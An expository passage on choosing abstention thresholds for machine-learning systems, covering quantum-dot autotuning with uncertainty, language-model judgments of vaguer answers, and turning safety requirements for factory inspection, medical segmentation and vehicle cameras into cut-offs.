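In the laboratory, a rejected output can lead to another measurement. *Robust Quantum Dots Charge Autotuning Using Neural Network Uncertainty* (2024) applies a threshold to the setup of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor devices that hold a few electrons and may be used in quantum computers. A procedure adjusts two voltages until the dot holds the intended number of electrons. On a map of the current at different voltages, thin lines mark where that number changes. Missing one line often makes the whole procedure fail. Two earlier studies of automatic tuning had failure rates of 25% and 43%.

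A small network classifies patches of 18 by 18 measurements by whether they contain a line. Its confidence is 2 × |0.5 − y|, where y is the output, between 0 and 1. A Bayesian version repeats the prediction with different sampled weights and defines confidence as one minus twice the standard deviation of the predictions. The validation sets contained too few errors to calibrate the confidences as probabilities, so the researchers calibrated only the threshold. They chose the value that best balanced the number of accepted errors against the number of rejected patches, with a ratio of 0.2. If this ratio expresses how bad a rejection is relative to an error, the method is an empirical version of Chow's rule.

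At best, the procedure found the right setting in over 99% of cases, and more than ten percentage points of this came from using uncertainty, according to the study. The test was retrospective, using 38 recorded maps from three kinds of device, so the procedure has not yet been shown to work on a device that it controls live.

The test involved a modest change of data, because the validation patches came from the same maps as the training patches, while the test map was always new. The results suggest that a threshold can still work despite ordinary variation between similar devices. They are weaker evidence that it would work on a new type of device, since the study trained on each type separately.

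### Usefulness after abstention

A threshold can lower the error rate and still make a product worse. Goren and colleagues, however, found that a language model more often preferred answers whose doubtful claims had been made vaguer. It compared 100 pairs of original and vaguer answers without being told which was which, and preferred the vaguer answer in 58 pairs and the original in 21, with 21 ties. A person who judged 30 of the pairs agreed with the model on 25.

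The result was reversed for GPT-5.2, the strongest of the five models: the original was preferred in 12 pairs and the cautious version in only 3. Yet GPT-5.2 had the largest improvement in AURC on biographies when the system made claims vaguer instead of deleting them. When a model makes few errors, making its claims vaguer removes more correct details than mistakes. AURC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show whether users would accept losing those details to remove the mistakes.

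Handing rejected inputs to a second model adds computation but corrects few errors if both models tend to err on the same inputs. Saeed and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which small decision models and larger language models used as judges showed this overlap.

### From a safety requirement to a cut-off

Operators usually start from a requirement on the whole system. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a factory that uses a network to inspect products and sends uncertain cases to a person. The requirement is that fewer than 1 in 10,000 products leave the factory with a defect.

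Suppose 1% of a factory's products are defective, and fewer than one defective product may leave the factory for every 10,000 made. If the network sends all 100 defective products in 10,000 to an inspector who misses 2% of them, two leave the factory, so no cut-off on the uncertainty score can meet the requirement. If the inspector misses nothing, the network may let through fewer than 1% of the defective products, or fewer than 0.2% if the defect rate rises to 5%. The right cut-off therefore depends on the inspector and the defect rate as well as the network.

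Sicking and colleagues propose to translate each requirement into several acceptance criteria. Each one names a kind of data, a measure of quality and a value that the measure has to reach. For the factory, they might look like this:

| Data | Measure | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| Normal production | Defects accepted as good | At most 0.5% |
| Normal production | Good products sent to the inspector | At most 5% |
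| New surface material | Defects accepted as good | At most 0.5% |
| Images from a dirty camera | Images rejected | At least 99% |

Each row permits a range of cut-offs, and the chosen cut-off has to lie in every range. If the first row requires t ≤ 0.08 and the second t ≥ 0.12, no single cut-off works, and the engineers need a better score, a separate check for dirty cameras, or a less demanding requirement. Sicking and colleagues stress that an uncertainty score often has to work on a wider range of inputs than the network itself, as the last two rows illustrate.

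Even a numerical requirement can be ambiguous. In one medical example, a system should not segment a CT image unless it is 99.5% certain. If this applies to each pixel, an image of 512 by 512 pixels could contain about 1,300 wrong ones. If it applies to the whole segmentation, someone first has to define an acceptable result, perhaps by a minimum Dice score. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of accepted segmentations meet that standard would take 598 accepted scans without a failure.

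A vehicle camera that records 30 images per second produces 108,000 per hour, so a threshold that rejects only 0.1% of them would reject 108 per hour. Drivers would not tolerate being asked to take over each time. A practical system would have to combine several images before it acts, but the errors in successive images are too closely related to treat as independent. An autonomous vehicle also passes outputs from one model to the next, for example from a pedestrian detector to a model that predicts where the pedestrian will walk. The detector's error rate does not by itself determine the error rate of the prediction, let alone the risk of a collision.

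Sicking and colleagues recommend that safety engineers, machine-learning researchers and product owners write the criteria independently, then check whether a system could satisfy all of them without serving their purpose. At least one criterion has to set a minimum share of inputs that the system must answer, to rule out a system that rejects everything. That minimum may also have to apply to each group of users separately because, as Salem and colleagues acknowledge, equal limits on error rates can leave some groups with far fewer answers than others.
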